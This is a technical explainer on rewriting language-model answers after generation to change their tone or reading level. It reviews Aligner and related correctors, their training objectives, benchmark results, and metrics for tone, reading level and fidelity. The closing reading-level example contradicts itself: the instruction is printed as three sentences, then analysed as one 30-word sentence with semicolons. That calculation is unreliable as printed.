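# Rewriting a language model's answers after generation: effects on tone, clarity and accuracy

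## What a rewriting pass is

A rewriting pass is an extra step in which a language model rephrases an answer that it or another model wrote, and the user reads the rephrased version. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply. The rewrite is meant to change how the answer reads, usually to make it kinder, calmer or simpler, without changing its content.

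The upstream model writes a draft answer to the user's question. A program then sends the question and the draft to the rewriter, and shows the user only the rewrite. The term "upstream" follows *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A prompted rewriter is a general model that works from a written instruction, such as "make this warmer, keep every fact". A trained rewriter is a model that has been adjusted using pairs of drafts and improved answers.

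The question travels with the draft because a draft like "Yes, but wait two hours" means little alone. This carries a risk. The rewriter is a language model too, and with the question in its input it can produce a direct answer of its own in place of a rephrased draft. Ji and colleagues write the whole arrangement as one probability:

P(rewrite | question) = sum over all possible drafts of P(draft | question) × P(rewrite | draft, question)

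Changing the rewriter doesn't change the drafts it receives. If the original model nearly always writes the wrong dose of a drug, a rewriter that preserves the content of its drafts will nearly always give the wrong dose too.

Here is an invented example. A user has twisted an ankle and asks whether ibuprofen would help, and how much to take. The draft:

> Ibuprofen will probably reduce the pain. Adults may take 200 to 400 mg every four to six hours, up to 1,200 mg in 24 hours without medical supervision. Anyone with a history of stomach ulcers must consult a doctor before taking it, because the drug can cause stomach bleeding.

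The rewrite:

> I'm sorry about your ankle. That sounds painful. Ibuprofen will probably reduce the pain. Adults can take 200 to 400 mg every four to six hours, up to 1,200 mg in 24 hours unless a doctor is supervising. If you have ever had a stomach ulcer, you need to talk to a doctor first because ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding.

The rewrite has a friendlier voice and shorter sentences, which lower its reading grade (an estimate of the US school grade a reader needs, based on sentence and word length). It keeps the dose, the interval, the daily ceiling and its exception, and the ulcer warning and the reason for it. It also keeps the word "probably", which a rewrite can easily drop.

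### What people confuse it with

The technique most similar to a rewriting pass is asking for kindness in the original prompt. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, a study of medical communication. Under their "Empathy Prompt", a model answered the medical question itself, with instructions to be emotionally aware. Under their "Rephrase Prompt", the model edited an answer that a physician had already written. The draft in a rewriting pass can therefore come from a person, as it did in much of the research on rewriting. A rewriting pass always leaves a draft, so anyone checking the result can compare the two versions and see whether a warning was lost. This isn't possible when the original prompt asks for kindness, because there is no plainer version.

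A filter also sits between the model and the user, but it can only allow an answer or block it. It can't make a harsh but correct answer gentler.

Self-correction is harder to distinguish from a rewriting pass because it also has a model rework text it has already written. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) describes methods such as Self-Refine and Reflexion, in which a single model writes an answer and then refines it repeatedly until the quality is acceptable. A rewriting pass may also use a single model for both steps, so the difference lies in how much the later step may change. Self-correction can discard the original reasoning and reach a new conclusion, and is often run for that purpose, but a rewriter that reaches a new conclusion has failed.

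A system built by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues goes further by correcting answers with retrieved evidence. It splits an answer into single claims, searches an outside source for passages relevant to each, and estimates the probability that each claim is true given those passages. It then gives a model the claims that look false or unverified, along with the evidence against the false ones, and the model revises the answer. The process repeats until a large enough share of the claims has support or that share stops rising. In the paper's worked example, the share rises from 0.42 to 0.93. Like a rewriting pass, the system works on a finished answer, but its purpose is to change the answer's factual claims, which a rewriting pass must leave alone.

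### Training the upstream model instead

The remaining alternative is to train the upstream model to write well, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Three training methods are relevant to the comparison with rewriting.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good answers and adjust the model's weights so that it is more likely to produce those answers, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For example, to make a model kinder, they would collect kind answers.

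Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses comparisons. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. It starts from a model that supervised fine-tuning has already taught to answer questions. People look at pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers train a separate reward model on those choices, so that it gives any answer a single score, r. A common assumption ties the scores to the choices:

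P(people prefer A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores mean people pick each answer half the time, and a one-point lead for A means they pick it about 73% of the time. In the last stage, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual version subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model's scores are only reliable for answers like those it was trained on.

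Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same kind of comparisons but no reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) that an answer's reward can be calculated from the optimal RLHF model itself. The reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the answer's probability under that model and its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels when two answers to the same question are compared, so developers can train directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

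These methods are alternatives to a rewriting pass for much the same job. Lambert describes preference training as largely about style, and illustrates style with two replies to someone panicking about a presentation tomorrow. The blunt one tells the person to practice the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The warm one calls the situation stressful and suggests one quick practice run, a choice of one or two main points, and rest. The warm reply is nicer, but it would fail as a rewrite of the blunt one because it changes the advice, with one practice run instead of several and a new suggestion about main points. Preference training compares whole answers, and nothing in the method itself keeps the content the same when the tone changes.

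### Why people want one

A rewriting pass is attractive mainly because it needs only the upstream model's text. Many of the strongest models are available only through an API, which lets outside software send text to a vendor's model and get text back, while the vendor keeps the weights. Some vendors sell fine-tuning as a service, but they can withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organizations that had never used the company's self-serve fine-tuning could no longer start using it from May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot create new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

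Training is still generally available. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service that lets customers fine-tune models on their own data with a few lines of code. But a team can't use training if it has settled on a particular closed model whose vendor won't train it.

A rewriter can also be reused with different upstream models. Ji and colleagues trained a corrector once and attached it to 11 models. This is useful because vendors retire upstream models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but may give as little as two weeks for a preview model, and it set October 23, 2026 as the removal date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4. A team that had trained its preferred tone into one of those versions had to repeat the work on a new base model, while a team with its tone in a separate rewriter could replace the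 upstream model and rerun its tests. This protection is partial, because a prompted rewriter usually runs on a vendor's model too, and the vendor will eventually retire that one as well.

Then there is speed of change. If users complain that the answers sound condescending, someone can edit a prompted rewriter's instruction and test the new version the same day. Fine-tuning needs new examples or new comparisons, a training run, and a check that nothing else got worse. (A trained rewriter gives up some of this advantage, since changing its behaviour also takes training.)

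A rewriting pass adds another model call to every answer. The rewriter cannot start properly until the draft is complete, so the user waits longer for the first word. The pass can also introduce new errors.

### A short history

The idea of fixing a text after generation, which researchers called post-editing, is older than today's chatbots. They first used it to repair content and later to adjust tone. The models in the early work described below were far weaker than current ones.

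One early version dealt with chatbots that contradicted the short profiles researchers gave them, which might include a job, some pets or a home town. *Generate, Delete and Rewrite* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2020) opens with an example of an otherwise good reply spoiled by a single word, "Colorado". The system had three components. A generator wrote a reply. A checker compared the reply with the profile and, if the profile did not support it, blanked out the tenth of the words that had most influenced that judgement. A rewriter then filled in the blanks. Blanking out more than a tenth made the task too hard for the rewriter to learn. Song and colleagues trained the generator and the rewriter toward the same targets, with shared word representations, so the rewriter was not yet a module that could be attached to an arbitrary model.

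Researchers have used a similar approach to correct automatic summaries. A survey by Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, describes a corrector that masked the names and other entities in a summary one at a time and used a question-answering model to fill each gap from the source document. It fixed about 26% of the unfaithful summaries and barely damaged the good ones. Li and colleagues still called post-editing an indirect solution to factual inconsistency rather than a fundamental one.

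For *Transferable Persona-Grounded Dialogues via Grounded Minimal Edits* (2021), researchers took replies from Persona-Chat, an existing collection of conversations, paired each one with a profile that contradicted it, and paid people to edit the replies. Each edit had to agree with the new profile, fit the conversation so far, and change as little as possible. The instruction to keep every fact comes directly from that last condition.

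Rewriters that could be added to a separate model appeared when large models were offered through APIs. In *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*, Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) trained a corrector with 250 million weights to improve the output of a model with 62 billion, using only the large model's text. On a standard test of grammar correction, the score rose from 59.9 to 62.5. On summarization, the corrector greatly improved the large model's output, but the same small model did slightly better when trained on the articles alone, without drafts. Vernikos and colleagues attributed this to the poor quality of the drafts, an early sign of the limits of working from another model's draft. By 2024, when Ji and colleagues published their corrector, the goals had widened from accuracy on a set task to helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and their tests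 included one for empathy.

### Fidelity and truth

Anyone judging a rewriting pass has to check both whether the rewrite keeps the facts in the draft and whether it is true.

A rewrite can be faithful to its draft and still be false. Suppose the upstream model in the ankle example had given the daily limit for ibuprofen as 4,000 mg, which is the limit for acetaminophen. A perfect rewriter would repeat that figure in a warm tone and short sentences. The rewrite would have complete fidelity, meaning that it said what its draft said, and it would be dangerous. A rewriter that quietly corrected the figure to 1,200 mg would produce a true answer but break its instructions.

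Li and colleagues make the same distinction in different terms. They judge output by its consistency with the input when the input already contains everything the output should say, as in translation or paraphrase, and by its correctness about the world when the model has to supply new content. In a rewriting pass, the upstream model's answer has to be correct, and the rewrite has to be consistent with that answer. Li and colleagues also divide unfaithful content into statements that contradict the source and statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In research on summaries that they review, more than half of the names and other entities that models added without support from the source were factually accurate. A reviewer who checks only for truth would accept these additions even though they are unfaithful to the source.

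The common automatic checks don't resolve this. Embedding similarity compares numerical representations of two texts to estimate roughly how much meaning they share. It measures only fidelity, and Barone and colleagues concede that it can miss a wrong dosage or an omitted clinical detail.

Some researchers require rewrites to preserve an answer's meaning exactly. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) includes a scoring guide for rewriting medical answers into styles such as a clinical note or a patient's own words. A rewrite must neither introduce errors nor correct existing ones. It also loses points for adding a caveat, such as advice to check with a doctor, because the caveat signals a doubt that the original did not express. These rules suit an experiment that needs the same answer in several styles, but a clinic would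 probably rather have a rewriter that caught the 4,000 mg error. The clinic would then be relying on the rewriter's own medical knowledge, without retrieved evidence, so it would have to test the rewriter's medical accuracy as well as its editing.

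## Building the rewriter by prompting or by training

Prompting a model to rewrite answers takes only a good instruction, while training one to do it takes thousands of corrected drafts. The trained model learns what it may change mostly from those drafts.

### Writing the instruction

A prompt like "Make this kinder" leaves most of the rewrite unspecified, so the model could add a greeting, double the length, or offer advice that the draft didn't contain. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reprints a much more detailed warmth prompt, which it credits to Ibrahim. Under this prompt, the model must write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" while preserving all factual details. It must copy code, equations and quotations exactly, add little length, and use bullet points only where the draft had them. It can't use emojis, and it can include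 a greeting only if the user's message was itself a greeting. The rest of the prompt describes warmth as empathy for the user's particular situation, reassurance, an informal style, and an inclusive "we".

The prompt covers a lot, but some of its instructions can conflict. It requires the model to reassure the user and preserve every fact, with no rule for what to do when the facts are frightening. It also has no instruction about hedges such as "probably". Its description of the audience is vague, which matters more for simplicity than for warmth. A simple explanation for a nurse differs from one for a worried parent, so a simplifying prompt should name the reader.

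"Not much longer" is vague too, and a number is easier to check. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) describes a rewriter with a length limit of 25% above or below the original. Unlike a tone rewriter, it was meant to correct the content of bad medical answers while keeping their format and tone. The researchers gave Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite each question with its bad answer and asked for accurate, safe and substantive advice. An AI judge's average bad-advice score fell from 81.0 to 1.7. A phrase like "accurate and safe" is evidently enough to make a model replace what an answer says, so it doesn't belong in an instruction that is only about tone. Still, 14 rewrites, or 0.8%, scored above 50. At that rate, a service that rewrites 10,000 answers a day would get about 80 failures daily, even with a clear instruction and a current model.

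The hardest rule to convey to a rewriting model is not to add information. In *From Generation to Collaboration*, Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) worked with 163 exchanges between physicians and patients who had had surgery for prostate cancer. They first gave a model the patient's question and the physician's reply, and asked it to make the reply more empathetic while keeping the meaning and writing style. A medical expert who reviewed the output found occasional inaccuracies and speculation, so the team added explicit limits on what the model could do. Additions were especially risky because most of the questions (91.4%, as classified by an AI model) could only be answered with the patient's own records. The rewriter had only the two messages, so any detail it added about the patient's recovery was a guess.

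Luo and colleagues also tried a prompt that allowed only essential changes. Models may not edit sparingly unless told to. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026) examined models prompted to improve literary translations in seven language pairs. It tested whether they focused on weak spots, as a human editor usually would, by checking whether they changed the words where model uncertainty had been highest in the first translation. The link was close to chance, and the edits were spread broadly across the text. This may not hold for answers to users, but if it does, a prompted rewriter will reword sentences that had nothing wrong with them, and each unnecessary change could alter a fact.

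### The same model or a second one

The simplest arrangement sends the draft back to the model that wrote it. Ji and colleagues compared this with Aligner, their separate trained rewriter. In one condition, called self-critique, the upstream model criticized its own answer and then revised it. They scored each method by comparing revised answers with the originals:

score = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws)

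A score of 26% could therefore mean 63 wins and 37 losses in 100 comparisons. It doesn't mean that the answers became 26% better.

With GPT-4 as the upstream model, self-critique scored 26.6% on helpfulness, against 17.5% for the version of Aligner with 7 billion weights. Aligner did better on harmlessness, at 26.9% against 15.3%. Self-critique was less dependable with a weak model. Beaver-7B, a small model trained for safety, scored −11.6% on harmlessness after criticizing itself, so its revisions lost more often than they won. A strong upstream model seems a reasonable choice for its own rewriter, then, and a weak one doesn't. (The comparison allowed changes of content, so it can't settle whether a model is good at preserving its own facts.)

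The reasons for using a second model as the rewriter are mostly practical. Rephrasing an answer is usually easier than producing one, so the second model can be smaller and cheaper to run, though one that is too small may misread a technical draft. A much stronger model is more likely to correct an error in the draft without instructions to do so, and nobody may notice the change before it reaches the user.

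### Training a rewriter on corrections

Separate correctors go back at least to Self-Corrector, from 2022. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes it as a second model trained on imperfect outputs and better versions of them, for tasks that included writing maths programs and removing toxic language. Self-Corrector also worked on a larger generator's outputs about as well as a new corrector trained for that generator would have.

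Aligner applied the idea to chatbot answers. Ji and colleagues gathered 27,000 questions, collected draft answers from several open models, and built 50,000 training examples, each with a question, a draft and a corrected answer. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, human annotators 27%, and Llama 2 70B 7%. If a draft was already helpful, harmless and honest, the team used it unchanged as the corrected answer.

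The AI correctors were instructed to remove harmful content, use no outside information, and change as little as possible. But the worked example they were given replaced nearly every sentence of the draft. A model trained on corrections like that will learn to change more than the written rules allow.

The training objective is short:

loss = average over the examples of −log P(correction | draft, question)

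Each token of the correction adds more to the loss the lower its predicted probability. A token given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one given 0.1 adds about 2.3. The method is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the draft added to the input. The researchers say they changed one line of a standard training program.

They also relate this objective to the combined probability given earlier, the sum over all possible drafts. No term in that sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as the term for the one draft in the training example:

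P(correction | question) ≥ P(correction | draft, question) × P(draft | question)

Taking negative logarithms turns this into an upper limit on the loss of the combined system:

−log P(correction | question) ≤ −log P(correction | draft, question) − log P(draft | question)

The last term depends only on the upstream model, so the developers can leave it out of training. The limit is loose because any particular long draft has a tiny probability. Reducing the first term lowers the limit, but developers can infer little from this about how often the pair will produce an ideal answer.

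The training objective does not treat factual errors differently from changes in wording. It penalizes changing 1,200 mg to 1,000 mg only through the probability of a few tokens, as it might penalize an unexpected adjective. If a trained rewriter preserves doses, it does so because the corrections it learned from preserved them.

#### Learning to copy first

A good correction usually consists mostly of text from the draft, so Ji and colleagues first trained the model to copy, as a warm-up, using examples in which the "correction" was identical to the draft. They then trained it on the real corrections.

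They tested how much warm-up was useful by using 2, 10, 20 and 50% of the training data and evaluating the results on two collections of questions about harmful topics. The warm-up improved the final rewriter. They put the best amount at 10,000 to 50,000 examples, a very wide range for a training set of 50,000. They acknowledge that the right amount is hard to determine, so a team training its own rewriter should expect to repeat this test.

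How much the finished model changed a draft depended on how good the draft was, so it wasn't simply choosing between copying and correcting. The researchers looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that separated correcting from copying, then added or subtracted it while the model wrote. Subtracting the pattern pushed the model toward copying the draft word for word, and adding it produced larger changes. The relationship was nearly linear (R² of about 0.93). Scans of the model's layers suggested that the early layers determined how much to correct and the later layers made the corrections.

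This is good evidence that the model has something like a single setting for how much it edits. Separate settings for style and content would be more useful, since a tone rewriter should be free to change a draft's style while leaving its content alone, even when the draft is poor.

Not every trained corrector learns to copy answers that need no changes. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) tested two correctors that were meant to learn to return safe answers unchanged. They counted an answer as changed if its similarity to the draft fell below a threshold such as 0.5. On one set of answers, w2s-aligner, which uses nearly the same prompt as Aligner, left roughly three quarters of the safe answers largely unchanged, while ethical-aligner rewrote almost every answer, safe or harmful. A team can easily run this check first,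 by giving the rewriter drafts that need no changes and counting how many it alters.

### Aligner's results on 11 upstream models

Ji and colleagues trained Aligner in three sizes, with 2, 7 and 13 billion weights, and attached each to the same 11 upstream models, all of which are old and weak by current standards. The table gives scores for five of the upstream models on two of the tests, using the formula above. The empathy test used messages from people who felt, for example, angry, lonely or proud. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of a common misconception.

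| Upstream model | Empathy, 2B | Empathy, 7B | Empathy, 13B | TruthfulQA, 2B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26.0% | 27.7% | 42.6% | −0.5% | −1.2% | −0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.3% | 25.6% | 43.7% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Claude 2 | 83.1% | 90.4% | 90.6% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 86.7% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 10.8% | 9.1% | 10.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | 97.7% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 10.0% | 11.8% | 16.9% |
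| Average of all 11 | 66.6% | 82.5% | 85.6% | 4.5% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

The empathy gains are large for every model. Even GPT-4's answers, which left the least room for improvement, lost clearly to the rewrites. But these scores don't isolate tone, because some rewrites in the paper also change the content. In one example, a parent is angry that a daughter watched YouTube against the rules, and Alpaca's draft recommends taking away her tablet. The kinder rewrite acknowledges the parent's anger but reverses the advice, recommending an honest conversation instead of taking away the tablet. In another example, someone has built a shelf from odd parts, and the draft offers help with any concerns about its stability. The rewrite tells the user that the shelf will surely be sturdy, which the model had no way of knowing.

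Aligner made Claude 2's very short answers more than three times as long on average. Rephrasing alone doesn't add that much length, so much of the 90% gain in empathy probably came from new material. Rewrites of Llama 2 70B's answers were about a quarter shorter than the drafts, so the rewriting may have removed padding, content or both.

The researchers used both GPT-4 and people as judges, but their published comparison of the two leaves out the empathy test, where the gains were largest. It covers helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty for four upstream models, and the scores were close. For GPT-4's answers, the helpfulness score was 12.5% from the AI judge and 14.0% from people.

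#### What TruthfulQA can and can't show

A rewriter that scores close to zero on TruthfulQA with GPT-4 might look like one that preserves facts. It's a weak test of that.

TruthfulQA measures whether an answer avoids a well-known falsehood, not whether a rewrite is faithful to the draft. If a draft rejects a medical myth and then gives a dose, an exception and a date, the rewrite could lose all three and still reject the myth. A score based on wins minus losses also lets repairs offset damage, so a rewriter that repaired 20 answers and damaged 20 others would score zero.

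A rewriter that never altered factual content would score about zero with every upstream model, however bad the drafts were. Elsewhere in the table, Aligner scored between 10.0 and 16.9% with Alpaca-7B, so it was correcting that model's facts. This is welcome in a system designed to improve answers, but it means the near-zero scores for GPT-4 could be due to its drafts having few errors that Aligner was able to fix.

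#### Two averages for helpfulness

The Aligner paper reports two average helpfulness gains for its 7-billion-weight rewriter, 68.9% in the abstract and 21.9% in the results, because they average different tests. The 68.9% is the average of the empathy score (82.5%) and a reasoning score (55.2%) from a collection of dialogues. The 21.9% is the average of the helpfulness scores on two safety datasets (27.6% and 16.1%). A quoted figure for Aligner's helpfulness gain is therefore ambiguous unless the tests are named.

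### Correcting sentence by sentence

Aligner waits for a complete draft. Some of the same researchers later built a version that corrects the answer while the upstream model is still writing it. In the design that Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, describe, the upstream model writes one sentence and the corrector rewrites or copies it. The corrected sentence joins the answer so far, and the upstream model continues from there. The training objective is almost the same as Aligner's, applied to one sentence:

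loss = average of −log P(corrected sentence | original sentence, question, answer so far)

The training corrections came from large models under a rule to rewrite bad sentences, improve neutral ones and keep good ones.

This arrangement suits maths, where one wrong step invalidates the steps that follow. An 8-billion-parameter corrector raised the accuracy of Llama 3 70B by 3.5 percentage points. It raised the accuracy of the smaller Llama 3 8B by 11.3 points, and a 2-billion-parameter corrector raised it by 6.1 points in roughly half the time. Users also see the first words sooner than with Aligner.

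The results for ordinary questions were much less steady. Lou and colleagues used a 2-billion-weight corrector on Llama 2 70B and measured the results after different numbers of rounds. By the same wins-minus-losses formula, helpfulness peaked at 76.1% after three rounds, then fell to 41.2% after seven and 9.9% after ten as the answers grew wordy. Harmlessness fluctuated, scoring −32.7% after two rounds and 36.0% after seven. The paper's headline figures, 41.2% and 36.0%, both come from round seven. Its comparison figures for Aligner, 21.3% and 7.2%, match those Ji and colleagues had reported for a particular set of harmful questions. Lou and colleagues drew their own questions from elsewhere, so the two systems may not have been tested on the same questions.

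A more basic drawback of the design for a tone rewriter is that each corrected sentence influences what the upstream model writes next, so a change of wording in the first sentence can lead to different advice in the fourth. The upstream model also never finishes an answer of its own, so there is no complete draft to compare with the result, or to show the user if the result fails a check.

### Separate rewards for separate goals

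A rewriter trained on corrections learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning instead trains it on scores of its own attempts, so developers can reward particular qualities, provided they can decide which qualities they want.

Shu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RewriteLM*, took this approach with a model for rewriting human text, and they did reward fidelity. They used an entailment model, which estimates whether one text follows from another, to check whether the rewrite followed from the source, which detects additions, and whether the source followed from the rewrite, which detects omissions. They labelled a rewrite good only if it scored at least 0.7 in both directions, changed enough of the wording, and had a suitable length when the task was to shorten or expand. They labelled all other rewrites bad and trained the reward model on pairs of good and bad rewrites.

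Li, Nham and colleagues (2025), in *Dr Genré*, replaced the single verdict with three scores. They wanted one model that could correct facts, change the style of a text and revise emails on request. "Agreement" measures whether the rewrite does what the instruction asked. "Coherence" measures whether it is consistent with itself, and "conciseness" favors fewer edits. The total reward is a weighted sum, with weights that depend on the task:

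reward = w₁ × agreement + w₂ × coherence + w₃ × conciseness

The developers first fine-tuned a model on examples from all three tasks, written by a larger model. For each prompt, they then sampled ten rewrites, had an AI judge score them, and used the best and worst to train one reward model for agreement and another for coherence. Conciseness didn't need a reward model because a program can count edits. They then used reinforcement learning to raise the weighted total of the three scores, with the usual penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

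Coherence mattered in the fact-correction task because correcting one statement can make it contradict another. In the paper's example, a text says that nobody knows Annette Kowalski's birth date, and later that nobody knows the age difference between her and Bob Ross. If a rewriter fills in only the date, the text contradicts itself. A baseline that replaced only the faulty statements scored 0.92 for agreement and 0.41 for coherence, while *Dr Genré* scored 0.79 and 0.64. A tone rewriter can create a similar inconsistency if it softens a warning in one paragraph but leaves a reference to it unchanged in another.

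On changes of style, agreement with the instruction was 0.82 when the developers prompted the small starting model with a few examples, 0.92 after fine-tuning and 0.96 after reinforcement learning. The score for whether the rewrite followed from its source rose only from 0.88 to 0.89. Training made the model much better at following instructions but hardly any better at avoiding additions, which makes sense because none of the rewards directly measures whether the rewrite keeps the source's meaning. In one email example, the AI judge praised a rewrite for adding "Celebrate with me!", which was in neither the original email nor the request.

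The two papers also differ on how much editing is good. Shu and colleagues rejected rewrites that changed too little, while *Dr Genré* was rewarded for changing less. A rewriter for tone needs plenty of freedom to change phrasing but very little to change numbers and conditions, and a single edit count can't distinguish between these changes.

Trained rewriters from 2026 add further controls of this kind. *StoryLens* (2026) rewrites stories to suit a reader's preferences. To control length during reinforcement learning, it penalizes rewrites outside 0.7 to 1.3 times the original length, with a weight of 0.15. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* (2026) rewards a model for matching a particular strength of style, such as "positive" rather than "very positive". The same method could help a team that wants slightly warmer answers but keeps getting gushing ones.

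*Reviser* (2026) describes a model that edits text through actions such as moving a cursor, typing and deleting. In principle, a model like this could preserve a sentence by leaving it alone. Ordinary rewriters generate the whole text again from left to right, so they have to correctly copy even the parts that should stay the same, such as a dose. Reviser's developers also trained a left-to-right rewriter of the same size on the same examples in the same order, so the two designs can be compared fairly.

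### Choosing between them

In direct comparisons, trained rewriters did modestly better than the prompted models of their day. Shu and colleagues had five language experts rate 80 examples on a scale from 0 to 2. Their trained model scored 1.65 for following the instruction, while prompted ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) scored 1.48. The gap was smaller for preserving content, at 1.84 against 1.78, and both models scored 1.96 for not adding or distorting facts. Human writers scored higher than both models on all three measures.

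Azmat and colleagues compared three trained correctors with two prompted models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on the same drafts. The figures below are the average percentage of cases in which a panel of reward models preferred the corrected answer to the draft.

| Rewriter | Kind | TruthfulQA | BeaverTails (harmful topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| granite-aligner, 2B | trained | 94.9 | 98.7 |
| w2s-aligner, 7B | trained | 79.4 | 92.9 |
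| ethical-aligner, 7B | trained | 16.7 | 48.4 |
| Mistral 7B | prompted | 86.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | prompted | 75.3 | 93.9 |

Trained correctors produced both the best and the worst results, with the two prompted models in between, so training alone doesn't guarantee a good result. Granite-aligner came first, but its lead calls for some caution. It corrects only the answers it judges harmful, and an unchanged answer can't be better than the original, so its score probably covers just the drafts it chose to rewrite, which would be the easiest to improve. The drafts also came from models with no safety training, and the judges agreed with one another only moderately (0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

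None of these comparisons includes a prompted model close to today's best. General models have improved much since GPT-3.5, and a prompted rewriter gets that improvement as soon as someone switches the model. For most teams with access to a strong model, prompting is probably the better place to start, particularly while they are still deciding what tone they want.

Training makes sense when the volume is high enough for a small model to save significant money, or when drafts contain private information that can't be sent to a vendor. It also helps when a style is easier to show than to describe. An organization with thousands of replies edited by experienced staff already has most of what it needs for training, since each record contains a question, a draft and a corrected version.

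A team can also combine prompting and training. Ji and colleagues instructed their trained Aligner to prioritize empathy, and its rewrites beat those of the uninstructed version by 17.7% for GPT-4's drafts and 21.8% for Llama 3 70B's, again counting wins minus losses. Another option is to start with a prompted rewriter, have reviewers fix its mistakes, and save the results as training data. The team should also save the drafts that needed no changes, because they teach the model to copy a draft that is already good. Reviewers have to compare each rewrite with its draft before approving it, because if they approve warm answers that have lost a warning, the trained rewriter will learn to drop warnings.

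## Measuring tone, reading level and fidelity

Judging a rewriting pass requires measuring at least tone, reading level and fidelity. Software can estimate all three cheaply, but a bad rewrite can still score well by the usual methods.

### Tone

A sentiment classifier sorts texts into categories such as negative, neutral and positive. Developers train it on labelled texts, often product reviews or social media posts, and it learns which wording goes with which label. Barone and colleagues used one with five categories, from very negative to very positive. They also used an emotion classifier, which gives a probability for each of 28 emotions, and treated "caring" as a sign of a supportive tone.

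These classifiers respond to what a text is about as well as its tone. A classifier may label an accurate warning about stomach bleeding very negative, however gently it is phrased, because the warning contains words that mostly occur in unhappy texts. The cause is easiest to see in older tools that add up scores from a word list. *Evaluating the Applicability of Existing Lexicon-Based Sentiment Analysis Techniques* gives the example of "pain", which generally has a negative connotation but in medicine usually just describes a symptom. These tools can also score the noun "patient" as positive, because the adjective is a compliment.

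Trained classifiers also misread clinical language. In a hospital note, "no further deterioration" is good news, and "patient comfortable" may describe someone who is dying. *From Sentiment to Signal* describes a comparison on nearly 199,000 intensive-care notes. General-purpose classifiers correlated with clinicians' labels at only 0.28 to 0.46, while tools built for clinical text reached 0.62 to 0.84. In *Using natural language processing to explore differences in healthcare professionals' language*, VADER, a widely used general-purpose tool, agreed with a clinical psychologist on 61% of about 100 documents. Most disagreements were between neighboring categories, such as negative and neutral.

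Sentiment classifiers can also label cautious wording as negative. When Barone and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 medical questions without clinical context, it often hedged, and the classifier labelled 82% of its answers to one set of questions very negative. The researchers attribute this to evasive, uncertain language rather than harshness. A rewriter could improve its sentiment score by deleting every "may" and "it depends", but this would make the answers less accurate.

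Switching to a clinical classifier doesn't solve the problem, because such classifiers usually measure something other than tone. In *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes* (Nagoor, Hederman and colleagues, 2026), five clinicians labelled 300 notes according to whether the writer seemed to think the patient was improving or deteriorating. They agreed only slightly (a kappa of 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even a perfect classifier of this kind would be unsuitable for measuring tone. If a draft tells a family that a patient is getting worse, a kind rewrite has to tell them the same thing, so this sort of sentiment should stay the same even when the tone changes.

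*Temporal Analysis of Patient-Centered Sentiment in Clinical Notes* uses a more suitable question. Two people rated 165 notes from the patient's point of view, and one of their ratings covered the emotional impact of the tone and language, disregarding the medical facts. Raters could judge a draft and its rewrite in the same way. Patients in the study by Barone and colleagues instead rated whether the tone "felt supportive and reassuring", and a rewrite can score well on that question by leaving out a risk.

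### Reading level

The two commonest formulas for reading level use only counts. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The Gunning Fog index estimates how many years of formal education someone needs to understand a text on first reading. It counts complex words, which generally means words of three or more syllables:

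index = 0.4 × (words / sentences + 100 × complex words / words)

Here is an invented instruction with 30 words and 54 syllables:

> Take the two tablets each morning with breakfast. Avoid alcohol and grapefruit juice completely during treatment. Contact your doctor immediately if you develop a persistent fever or notice yellow skin.

A 30-word sentence with two semicolons and an average of 1.8 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 0.39 × 30 + 11.8 × 1.8 − 15.59 = 17.35, which is postgraduate level. Replacing the semicolons with full stops cuts the average sentence length to 10 words, and the grade becomes 0.39 × 10 + 11.8 × 1.8 − 15.59 = 9.55. The grade falls by almost eight without any change to the words, and the Fog index falls by a similar amount, from 18.7 to 10.7. Shorter sentences often help readers, but the semicolons already marked the breaks here, so the text can't have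 become eight grades easier to read.

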